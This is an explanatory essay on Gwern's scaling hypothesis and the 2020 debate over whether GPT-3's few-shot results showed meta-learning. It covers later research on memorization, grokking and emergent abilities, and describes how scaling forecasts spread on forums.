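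Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. On that estimate, a table of memorized sums takes less space than the general method for two-digit numbers and much more for three-digit ones. Internet text contains sums of every length, so a sub-model that memorized them all would be enormous, and it would still fail on any sum missing from the text. At some point the simplest sub-model that predicts the data well is one that does the addition. Gwern thinks this change may be abrupt, and calls it a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water freezing.

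He explains meta-learning in the same way. When the training text contains too many slightly different tasks to learn separately, a general procedure for picking up tasks takes fewer resources than a collection of task-specific procedures. He suggests that GPT-2 was too small for this, or had not trained long enough on enough data.

### What later research supports

The step from memorizing to generalizing has the most support. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much GPT-type models could memorize by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on real text, they memorized until they reached this capacity, then memorized less as they began to learn patterns that applied to many texts.

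If the same figure holds for GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than any model tested, its capacity was about 630 billion bits, too little to memorize all its training data. GPT-3's final loss of 1.73 nats is about 2.5 bits per token, so reproducing its 300 billion training tokens exactly would have taken about 750 billion bits in addition to the patterns it had learned.

However, the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter weakens the example of addition. A table of every sum of two numbers up to 999 needs at most 11 million bits, or about 3 million parameters, which is less than 0.002% of GPT-3. Lack of room alone would not have forced GPT-3 to learn how to add numbers of that size. The pressure to learn would have had to come from everything else competing for the space, or from sums it had not seen before.

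Larger networks can also memorize more. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) confirmed this by training networks of several sizes on 12,769 examples with random labels, which a network can only memorize. A larger network therefore needs more data before memorizing stops working. This fits the BigGAN and BiT results, where larger networks needed larger datasets.

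A phenomenon called grokking closely resembles Gwern's account of addition. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small sets of examples generated by simple rules. A network could learn all its training examples while still scoring at chance on examples it had not seen, and then, much later, reach a perfect score on those too. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) identified a critical amount of data beyond which language models gradually shift from memorizing to generalizing.

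In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that grokking matters in practice. It occurs mostly in small artificial datasets and weakens as they grow, and attempts to observe it in realistic training have failed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar object that this required starting with parameter values far larger than usual. Grokking shows that a network can move from memorizing to a general rule, but it is weak evidence that large language models do so abruptly.

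Double descent, in which a model's error on new data may fall, rise, and then fall again as the model grows, is relevant to Gwern's claim that large networks favor simple solutions. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak at the size where a model can only just fit its training data. Beyond that size, there are several ways to fit the data, and training may settle on a better one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that the larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, meaning they can be described more briefly, which is close to the preference for simplicity that Gwern proposed. But researchers observed double descent three decades ago, and it also occurs in simple linear models, so it is not peculiar to neural networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models,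 probably because ordinary training methods suppress it.

The idea that a network works by averaging many sub-models remains a conjecture. Gwern also drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the evidence for this strong. But researchers have no practical way to find the small network without first training the large one, and its existence does not show that the large network averages anything. These studies also do not show that GPT-3's meta-learning arose in the way Gwern describes.

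*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) challenges the conclusion that a network must have found a general rule if it gives the right answers. It distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which it defines as the internal use of simplified descriptions to solve a broad range of problems. A pocket calculator, for example, is highly capable at arithmetic but not intelligent. By this standard, a network's correct sums would not show that it had found a method as compact as the one taught in school. According to the paper, emergent intelligence is unproven in language models.

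### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Gwern wrote that a problem nobody can solve at a small scale may suddenly become straightforward at a much larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tests, such as multi-step reasoning tests, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then do much better.

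Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how the tests were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a test that accepts only exactly correct answers can show a sharp jump while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens improve smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, its score is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At 70% per token the score is 3%, but at 90% it is 35% and at 99% it is 90%.

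This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some discontinuities remain under a smoother measure. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups. If one group has the ability and the other lacks it, the average over many models may rise gradually even though each model makes a jump. The survey also points to reorganizations inside the networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models too, which suggests that the jumps are real but do not require a large model.

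The blessings of scale do not depend on whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring. If an ability improves smoothly, the larger model still gains it, and researchers have a better chance of predicting it. To forecast when the ability becomes useful, they would still have to know how accurate the model must be on each token. But Gwern's suggestion of a phase transition would lose much of its support if every jump came from the scoring.

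### Gwern's predictions of May 2022

Predictions test the blessings of scale better than a list of past successes does. For the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, Gwern posted *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* on Reddit, setting out what he expected over the next two years. He wrote that the scaling curves had not bent and that new blessings of scale were still appearing. He later added notes, several dated 2025, on how his predictions had turned out.

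| What Gwern expected in 2022 | His later note |
|---|---|
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples | Not yet proven; researchers abandoned the work |
| Continual learning will come naturally to networks that keep training on new data | Scaling research strongly supports it, but nobody uses it in practice yet |
| Neural networks will displace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
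| Simple networks without attention, the core of the transformer, may prove sufficient | Still plausible, but they remain inferior and unused |
| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may or may not generalize remarkably | Unknown, because Google redirected DeepMind to building a rival to ChatGPT |
| Having models reason in text and train on their own output will bring further gains | Still true in 2025 |
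| Large companies will fear bad publicity too much to give users direct access to their models | His most important wrong prediction |

Gwern graded his own forecasts and left several ungraded, including that video generation would be the next field where scaling succeeded and that self-driving cars would make no major progress. He excuses his mistake about public access by saying that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw the popularity of ChatGPT, which pushed its rivals to release their own models. That prediction was about how companies behave, whereas adversarial robustness and continual learning test the technical claim more directly, because Gwern described both as speculative blessings of scale that researchers would confirm.

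Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, with small changes that people barely notice but that make a network misclassify them. Gwern relied on a mathematical argument that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it, so he expected the largest vision models to solve the problem without further research into special defenses. In 2025 he attributed the lack of proof partly to a massive shift toward small models. If that is the reason, the prediction is untested, and a benefit of scale is of little use unless someone finds it worthwhile to build a large enough model.

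Continual learning means that a network keeps learning without losing what it already knows. Gwern still considered the research encouraging in 2025, but developers were not relying on it. Three years after his essay, neither problem had disappeared in practice.

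## The dispute over what GPT-3's few-shot results showed

Gwern counted GPT-3's few-shot learning among the "blessings of scale". If a large enough network can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, developers may not need to invent a new method for every skill, and the scaling hypothesis becomes much more plausible. Within days of the paper's release, nostalgebraist argued, first on Tumblr and then on LessWrong, that OpenAI's experiments did not show that GPT-3 could learn this way. GPT-3 might have learned something new from the examples, or it might only have used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply.

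### What OpenAI measured

Brown and colleagues tested their eight models on the same tasks with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with many examples. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the models were given no examples, and faster when they were given many. The team suggested that larger models might be better at meta-learning.

The most dramatic results came from two-digit addition. Each model answered 2,000 questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only exact answers counted as correct.

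| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 350 million | 0.65% | 0.55% | 4.10% |
| 760 million | 0.70% | 3.15% | 3.50% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85% | 4.00% | 4.50% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10% | 12.1% | 8.90% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

The six smallest models never reached 20% accuracy, whereas the largest was almost perfect after a single example. But three of the models did better with one example than with 50. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference was 17.5 percentage points, far more than chance would produce on 2,000 questions. If the examples had been teaching these models to add, 50 should have worked better than one.

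OpenAI also checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers. The team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from the test and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes often involved forgetting to carry a 1, which the team took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. A LessWrong reader objected that a model would make the same mistake if it had memorized the sums of single digits and applied them column by column. But such a model could get at most 55% of two-digit sums right, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require a carry. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, so it was carrying.

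Differences in training can evidently make the steep rise in addition accuracy occur at a much smaller model size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper from the research collective EleutherAI, compares OpenAI's models with others on addition without examples in the prompt. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 23.8% of two-digit sums right. OpenAI's model of similar size got 2.5%, and its 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4%.

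The effect of examples on the full GPT-3 varied from task to task:

| Task | No examples | 1 example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% (50 examples) |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% (50) |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% (100) |
| Restoring a word such as "lyinevitab" to "inevitably" | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% (100) |
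| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 (32 per test) |
| Translating Romanian into English (BLEU score) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 (64) |

BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. In every row except four-digit addition, the first example helped more than all the later ones combined.

Brown and colleagues thought the word puzzles were the best evidence that GPT-3 learns from its prompt. It could rarely solve them without examples, and the team thought they were so artificial that the training text probably did not contain them. The puzzles were also hard for GPT-3 because its tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so it had to work out which letters each token contained. Even with 100 examples, it reversed fewer than 1% of words correctly.

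### What nostalgebraist found disappointing

*GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". Nostalgebraist had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, which ran his Tumblr bot, and considered it a real advance because it showed how much transformers could gain from size when few people knew this. By 2020, several groups had already built transformers larger than GPT-2.

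Nostalgebraist would have been impressed by evidence that GPT-3 learned progressively as it read, needing as few examples as a person does. Such evidence would have answered some of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's criticisms of language models. But OpenAI's charts mostly showed performance against model size. On his first reading, nostalgebraist found only one chart that plotted performance against the number of examples. It was for SuperGLUE, and the curve was nearly flat after the first example. He later noticed a second chart, for the task of removing inserted symbols, and found it more impressive, but it did not change his mind.

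The SuperGLUE figures only partly support him. Going from one example to 32 raised GPT-3's score by just 4.3 points, but it lowered the smallest model's score by 4.2 points, from 54.4 to 50.2. So GPT-3, the largest model, did make better use of extra examples, as OpenAI had said.

Nostalgebraist was also unimpressed by GPT-3's scores. On the SuperGLUE test set, it scored 71.8 with examples in the prompt. BERT-Large, a Google model about one five-hundredth of its size, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. He thought this was an odd way to show off a remarkable model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, though, since BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 examples from the benchmark and GPT-3 was given 256.

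#### The fiftieth example

His most important objection concerned addition. Suppose GPT-3 has not memorized the answers. nostalgebraist saw two ways it could be working them out:

- **It learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text.** In that case the examples should hardly matter, because GPT-3 already knows what a plus sign means.
- **It has a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system.** In that case the examples would matter, because they would tell GPT-3 which system it was looking at. It should then also be able to learn a "fake arithmetic" in which the plus sign means something else.

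nostalgebraist thought the second would be remarkable in a language model, and doubted that OpenAI believed it. He guessed that the team was separating knowing how to do a task from knowing that this is the task to do now. Training would provide the first and the prompt the second. But then 50 examples are far too many. Anyone who can add has recognized the task long before the fiftieth, which could only rule out something absurd, such as a system that looks like addition 98% of the time.

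Later evidence from a smaller model fits his objection. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on adding numbers of up to nine digits. Giving it more than two examples made only a marginal difference. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model good at it to have learned general rules, and they concluded that Gemma had not learned them.

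Four-digit addition is harder for him to explain. GPT-3's accuracy nearly doubled when it was given 50 examples instead of one, although one is enough to show what the task is. A possible explanation draws on his later point that a language model is meant to continue a text as its author would, mistakes included. Fifty correct sums are evidence that the author is good at arithmetic, so the later examples might make GPT-3 more likely to give the right answer without teaching it anything about addition.

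#### The made-up words

nostalgebraist thought OpenAI had neglected its most interesting experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Developmental linguists give children similar tests, and earlier language models had struggled with them.

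He counted six successes in six tries and could not understand why OpenAI had not repeated the test on a larger scale, as it had with some 40 tasks he found less interesting. The correct count is five out of five, because a person wrote the first of the six answers as an example. One of the five was slightly awkward, with GPT-3 turning "screeg", a verb meaning to swing a sword at something, into "screeghed at each other". Five sentences are too few to measure reliability, but GPT-3 must have learned the meaning of "farduddle" from the prompt rather than in training, even if it already knew how to use a new verb.

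### The replies on LessWrong

Gwern compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the peer reviewer in academic jokes who raises petty objections. He pointed out that half the paper's charts compared results with zero, one and many examples, and that nostalgebraist had missed charts by skimming. When nostalgebraist asked Gwern what he thought was most significant about the paper, Gwern accused him of feigning ignorance. nostalgebraist denied this and said he could not usefully continue the discussion. Another user objected to Gwern's tone.

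Gwern was right that the GPT-3 paper varied the number of examples. But comparing results with zero, one and 50 examples does not show what happens in between, which is what nostalgebraist wanted to know.

In the comments on *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist explained why he also doubted that few-shot learning would be useful. In his work, taking a few days to prepare training data for the exact problem gave better results than anything he could do without that data. Few-shot learning replaced those days with a search for a good prompt, and it usually gave worse results and used much more computing power.

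Another commenter thought nostalgebraist was overlooking the trend. The commenter listed eight tasks on which the smaller models made little progress and a larger one then improved sharply, and argued that performance on other tasks might jump in the same way at a still larger size. After looking at the charts again, nostalgebraist thought most of the jumps were noise.

Both had a point. Scores on CB, one of the eight tasks, come in steps of about 1.8 percentage points, which implies that the test had only 56 questions. The jump from 66% to 82% therefore amounts to nine questions. On the third round of ANLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 reached about 40%. OpenAI estimated the noise on this test at about 1.2 points, so the improvement is probably real, and the improvement at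 adding numbers certainly is.

Some readers went much further. One called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI" and its arithmetic results among the most revolutionary of the decade, saying that the model had worked out what addition is from 50 examples. Another raised their estimate of the chance that scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence from below 30% to above 60%. This reader expected a model 10 to 100 times larger to use calculus and trigonometry much as people do, given a few examples.

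GPT-3's results without examples contradict the first of these readings. It got 76.9% of two-digit sums right without any, so it had learned most of what it knew about addition during training.

A third reader argued that general reasoning was the simplest explanation for success on so many different tasks, and that people assume it is hard to develop only because it is so useful. In reply, nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on several invented versions of arithmetic. If GPT-3 was reasoning generally, it should do roughly as well on them as on real arithmetic, and its score should depend on how complicated the invented rules were, not on how closely they resembled the real ones. Someone else warned that many people would fail this test too. Inferring the rule of an invented operation is a standard kind of IQ question.

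Rohin Shah took a position between the two sides in his summary for the Alignment Newsletter. He called the paper a powerful demonstration that training on sufficiently varied tasks could lead to general reasoning, but he too wondered why GPT-3 should need 50 examples of addition. He noted that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. The addition results support this, since the largest model did better with no examples than the second largest did with one or 50.

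### How much a prompt reveals

Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret GPT-3's failures. Gwern argued that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", because a wrong answer may result from an unclear prompt, too few examples, or bad settings.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, can hide knowledge in this way. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so if that token starts a wrong answer, the model will give the same wrong answer every time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* said this had happened in some widely shared examples of GPT-3's stupidity. The same model might answer correctly almost every time if the user sampled several answers at a higher temperature and ranked them.

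Gwern also blamed the tokenizer for some of GPT-3's failures, and nostalgebraist agreed with him on this point. After Scott Alexander's post on GPT-3 revived the argument about arithmetic, nostalgebraist described in *bpe blues +* how the tokenizer interferes with sums. It may store one four-digit number as a single token and split the next into two, so digits with the same place value do not line up. The problem persisted after GPT-3, and *Tokenization counts* (2024) examined how tokenization affects arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers.

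One of GPT-3's worst results illustrates Gwern's rule. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. OpenAI reported that it had tried several phrasings without success. A commenter later pointed out that another user, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap just by writing better prompts.

The rule is logically sound, but it makes claims about GPT-3's abilities hard to refute, because a defender can always blame the prompt. It also leaves unclear what a success proves, because someone who tries 30 prompts and finds one that works has contributed their own knowledge of language to the result.

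#### janus's translation experiments

The pseudonymous writer janus tested how the examples in few-shot prompts affected GPT-3's performance. In *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, which nostalgebraist later summarized, janus tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on translating French into English. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation.

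An average score does not show whether a model translates poorly or often fails to attempt the task. Suppose a model earns a BLEU score of 39 on the translations it attempts, but it attempts only half and gets almost nothing for the rest. Its average will be about 19.5, close to what GPT-3 scored on Romanian without examples. If one example makes the model attempt every translation, its average will double even though it translates no better than before.

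janus's results suggested that this was happening. Once the prompt made the task clear, more examples did not help, and sometimes a single example did harm because GPT-3 treated its content as relevant to the next sentence. Larger models also gained more from a plain instruction. For translation, this is strong evidence that the examples locate a skill GPT-3 already has, which is also what common sense suggests, since nobody could learn French from 64 pairs of sentences. janus tested only a few tasks, however, and the conclusion does not automatically carry over to word puzzles or invented words.

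### The enthusiasts' argument, premise by premise

In a later review of his 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it. He still thought the word "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, and that OpenAI had spent most of the paper matching BERT when it could have been looking for things no earlier model could do.

He withdrew several other points. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and he admitted that he was wrong to call the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, because it is useful to know what happens after such a large increase in size. He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but recognized that he had treated this as settled when others did not believe it. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI began selling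 access to GPT-3 through a prompt-based interface.

In November 2021 he published an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021). It sets out the argument he attributed to Gwern and others in four premises:

1. Developers can keep lowering a language model's loss just by adding compute and data, so somebody will.
2. The loss could continue to fall until only the true randomness of text remains.
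3. A model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes the model noticeably more intelligent.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three. The fourth is necessary because the others say nothing about speed. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much compute, the argument matters now. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, the argument is irrelevant in practice. Nearly all the abilities that matter might also depend on the last tiny fraction of the loss.

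He thought the enthusiasts' only evidence for the fourth premise was that GPT-3 seemed more intelligent than GPT-2, and he doubted that prompting could show this. A larger model is better both at doing a task and at guessing which task the user wants, and a few-shot score combines the two. He preferred what he called ecological evaluation, in which a model has a direct incentive to use its ability, as a mouse does when there is food at the end of a maze. Fine-tuning gives a language model that kind of incentive.

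A fine-tuned BERT-Large had matched GPT-3 on many tests. He concluded that either GPT-3 had learned far more than its prompts revealed, or making a model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence. He wrote in his draft that nobody knew which was true. Before publishing, he added a correction, because researchers had found in March 2021 that tuning the prompt automatically made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

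#### Why he expected gradual improvement

nostalgebraist also had a theory of what scaling does. Because loss is the logarithm of a probability, a model gains as much by raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% as from 50% to 100%. Either change saves one bit. Training therefore rewards a model for reducing its worst weaknesses first, and a small model becomes passable at almost everything before a larger one becomes excellent at anything.

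For example, OpenAI had reported that models needed about 3 billion parameters to understand the order in which American presidents served. nostalgebraist gave a dated list of presidents to GPT-2 models, the largest of which has half that many parameters, and looked at their predictions for each next name. The correct name was often among a small model's ten best guesses even when it was not the first.

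In nostalgebraist's experience, larger models simply went longer before producing something absurd. GPT-3 once began with an accurate encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital, and finished with a bland review. He predicted that GPT-4 would still produce such absurdities, but less often.

Addition was the only sudden improvement he knew of. He then added a note about preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, in which performance improved smoothly on two tasks and jumped on two others at around 100 billion parameters.

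janus's reply on LessWrong accepted part of this picture. GPT-3 could sort a list of integers with one kind of prompt but did worse when given a plain description or a set of examples. It had clearly learned more than shallow patterns, janus argued, yet it could not always reach what it had learned. janus agreed that GPT-3 did not behave as if it had a central store of skills. This makes the choice between locating a skill and learning one less clear-cut, because a skill that works with only some prompts is neither simply present nor absent.

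### The prediction about abstract reasoning

nostalgebraist made a prediction that later events can test. He expected larger language models to have a great effect on the world but not to be intelligent in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would remain one of their weaker abilities, and "little will come of it".

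That forecast has failed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Lean would have rejected a text that only sounded like reasoning. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Aaronson also reported that OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm the same day that multiplies integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. According to an October 2026 note on the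 algorithm by the mathematician David Harvey, researchers had widely believed that n log n was the best possible bound.

nostalgebraist could fairly reply that he was predicting what would happen if developers made models like GPT-3 larger. Since then they have added reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length before answering. He had also allowed that language models might become components of an AGI. The proofs therefore do not establish his opponents' fourth premise, that lower loss by itself brings intelligence quickly enough. But he had expected abstract reasoning to stay weak in the larger models of the future, and it has become one of their greatest strengths.

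The proofs do not settle whether few-shot prompting is learning. A model could learn mathematics thoroughly in training, use its prompt only to identify the problem, and still prove a famous conjecture. A proof does require the model to work with definitions and intermediate results that it has just written and never saw in training, much as GPT-3 worked with "farduddle". But that involves deriving consequences from a stated definition, whereas nostalgebraist's fake arithmetic would test whether a model can infer an unstated rule from examples.

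Even a model that passed that test by inferring the rule of an invented operation might still be recognizing a task in some sense, because it may have learned during training how to infer rules in general. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognizing a task the model has seen in the same form to learning a skill from scratch, and thought GPT-3's place on it might differ from task to task. Translation belongs near the recognition end, while the word puzzles and invented words are closer to learning from scratch. OpenAI defined "meta-learning" broadly enough to cover the whole spectrum, in a footnote that many people who read the paper's title would not have seen.

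## How the claim spread and was turned into forecasts

Within about three months of the GPT-3 paper, forum users were giving dates by which a larger GPT might transform the world economy, though the paper contains no such dates. Writers strengthened the claim as they summarized one another, and several turned it into numerical forecasts that can be compared with later models.

### From a newsletter to "GPT-6 or GPT-7"

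OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. Gwern later wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it came out "to no fanfare and much scoffing". His commentary was one section of his May newsletter, titled "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory". The rest of the issue covered subjects ranging from genetics to fan-made music. The commentary reached LessWrong through a link post.

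Gwern had already gone further than OpenAI by arguing that a steadily falling loss might be enough to reach AGI.

Scott Alexander published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post" on Slate Star Codex on June 10. He said he was no expert, presented the disagreement between Gwern and nostalgebraist, and did not try to settle it. His post brought the argument to a much larger audience and included the objections to it, which many later retellings left out.

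OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3 that month, and their samples probably persuaded more people than the loss curves did. Gwern published a large collection of GPT-3's poems, parodies and stories. In a Reddit thread Gwern started about them, one reader was amazed by "The Universe Is a Glitch", a poem in which a vast machine mind shuts itself down. Gwern ran the same prompt again and got poems about endangered species, a tattoo and Starbucks, which the reader found "definitely not quite as good". Readers of such collections mostly saw the better results.

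People without direct access to GPT-3 often tried it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered it to paying subscribers as the "Dragon" model. In the comments on Hippke's *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), one user reported that GPT-3 could produce only gibberish in Russian. Another user got a passable Russian love poem to coffee, and found that the game used its smaller "Griffin" model for anyone who chose a custom prompt. The game's developer later acknowledged limiting its use of GPT-3, so some of that summer's judgments of GPT-3 were based on a different model.

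On July 26, a LessWrong user called orthonormal published "Developmental Stages of GPTs". A question posted to the site soon afterwards, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, quotes the post's main claims that transformative AI might take "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" and that "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". Transformative AI here means AI with an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution. The line about GPT-6 is easier to remember and repeat than Gwern's forecast, but it doesn't specify a level of loss or an amount of compute, as Gwern had done for his dates.

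Two days later, the technology news site Slashdot carried *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), a post by Andy Jones arguing that large companies could already afford much bigger models. By then the discussion had spread beyond people who followed AI safety.

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarized the GPT-3 paper in June 2020 and Gwern's essay in mid-2021. Shah explained the pretraining thesis with his own examples. In one, a model must be able to add to reliably finish a sentence about someone who starts with six eggs and finds fourteen more. He also repeated the main objection, that a network might need 10¹⁰⁰ parameters to learn all this or might stop improving at 2 bits per character.

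But Shah's summary was more optimistic than its source about how soon there would be enough compute. Shah wrote that the scaling laws had shown that models could reach the interesting range of loss with compute that "seemed feasible in the near future". The summary left out Gwern's extrapolation that reaching human-level loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would not be affordable until 2038 unless spending kept growing at an extraordinary rate.

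### What Gwern wrote in 2020

Gwern revised *The Scaling Hypothesis* for years, so the essay people read today differs from the text that circulated in June 2020. One bibliography dates the essay to May 28, 2020, the day OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, but the page now links to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Gwern also replaced the original section on the newsletter's page with a link to the essay.

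Some of the argument was certainly in the early version. The original heading already contained "scaling" and "deep theory". While the commentary was still part of the newsletter, Gwern referred readers to it in a forum comment for a theory of scaling that he credited to Moravec, Sutskever and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He called the theory an extreme fringe one that had turned out to be correct. The comparison with human prediction also seems to have been in the early version, since the addresses of two old newsletter footnotes now lead to it. The definition of the hypothesis had its present wording by mid-2021, when Shah quoted it.

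The rest of the page is less safe to attribute to the 2020 text. For example, his remark about the lack of public predictions dates from late 2020, after the first round of debate. To judge his foresight, readers need to know which sentences he wrote before the events they describe.

### How many people it reached

Evidence that the claim reached people beyond Gwern's 5,000 or so subscribers is patchy. Shah called the scaling hypothesis "easily the most important hypothesis relevant to AI forecasting" and said Gwern's essay was the best public account of it he knew. In the Reddit thread about the samples, a graduate student working on AI and language said reading them had moved their estimate for human-level AI about 30 years earlier. But that thread had only 14 comments, and the student was reacting to poems and stories, not to the argument about loss.

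These reactions came from people who chose to read about the subject. The posts had become well known on a few websites but had not persuaded most of the field. In 2021, Shah found it "a bit shocking" how few people took the hypothesis seriously, even after GPT-3 and the coding assistant Copilot.

### Extending the benchmark curves

Falling loss is a poor guide to which tasks a larger model will be able to do. Two LessWrong writers tried to predict this from the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes.

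Hippke's *Predictions for GPT-N* looked at 63 benchmarks, counting variants. He fitted curves to a few and judged the rest by eye. Performance was improving exponentially with model size on arithmetic, and steadily on trivia questions and the eight language tests in SuperGLUE. It seemed to be leveling off on translation and ten other tests. He concluded that about half the skills would probably not improve much in larger models, and that further scaling would probably not produce an all-knowing "oracle".

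A commenter pointed out that any accuracy score has to level off as it nears 100%, so a flattening curve may only mean that a test is nearly solved. This happened with HellaSwag, one of Hippke's ten tests, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a short scene. GPT-3 got 79.3% right and GPT-4 got 95.3%, so the error rate fell by more than three quarters.

Another reader, who used GPT-3 to translate and to study Indonesian, objected to measuring translation by BLEU, which gives no credit for choosing the right tone or explaining a cultural reference. This reader thought GPT-3 was remarkably good at both.

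#### Finnveden's method

Lukas Finnveden made a more careful attempt at the end of 2020 in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled every score so that 0 was the score expected from guessing and 1 was the best achievable.

He then plotted scores against loss instead of model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, which makes the benefit of size look smaller than it is. Plotting against loss avoids this problem, as long as two models with the same loss are about equally good at other tasks.

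Finnveden fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top) to most categories, and thought the sigmoid was the more sensible guess. He then used the formulas from Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much compute each level of loss would take. Those formulas contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters, so he used the one that requires more data and compute.

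Finnveden's charts also made GPT-3 look less like a sudden leap. OpenAI's average across all benchmarks had curved sharply upward at the largest model size. Ten of those benchmarks tested arithmetic, more than twice as many as in the typical category, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic pulled up the average. When he gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller models suggested it would.

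#### One benchmark worked through

HellaSwag shows how such a projection works. This version uses only two of the eight models, so it is rougher than Finnveden's.

Each question has four possible endings, so guessing scores 25%. To put a score on the common scale, subtract 25 and divide by 75. OpenAI's model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 54.9%, or 0.40 on this scale, with a loss of about 2.2. GPT-3 scored 79.3%, or 0.72, with a loss of about 1.8. (The scaling formula predicts 1.73, but GPT-3 did slightly worse than predicted.)

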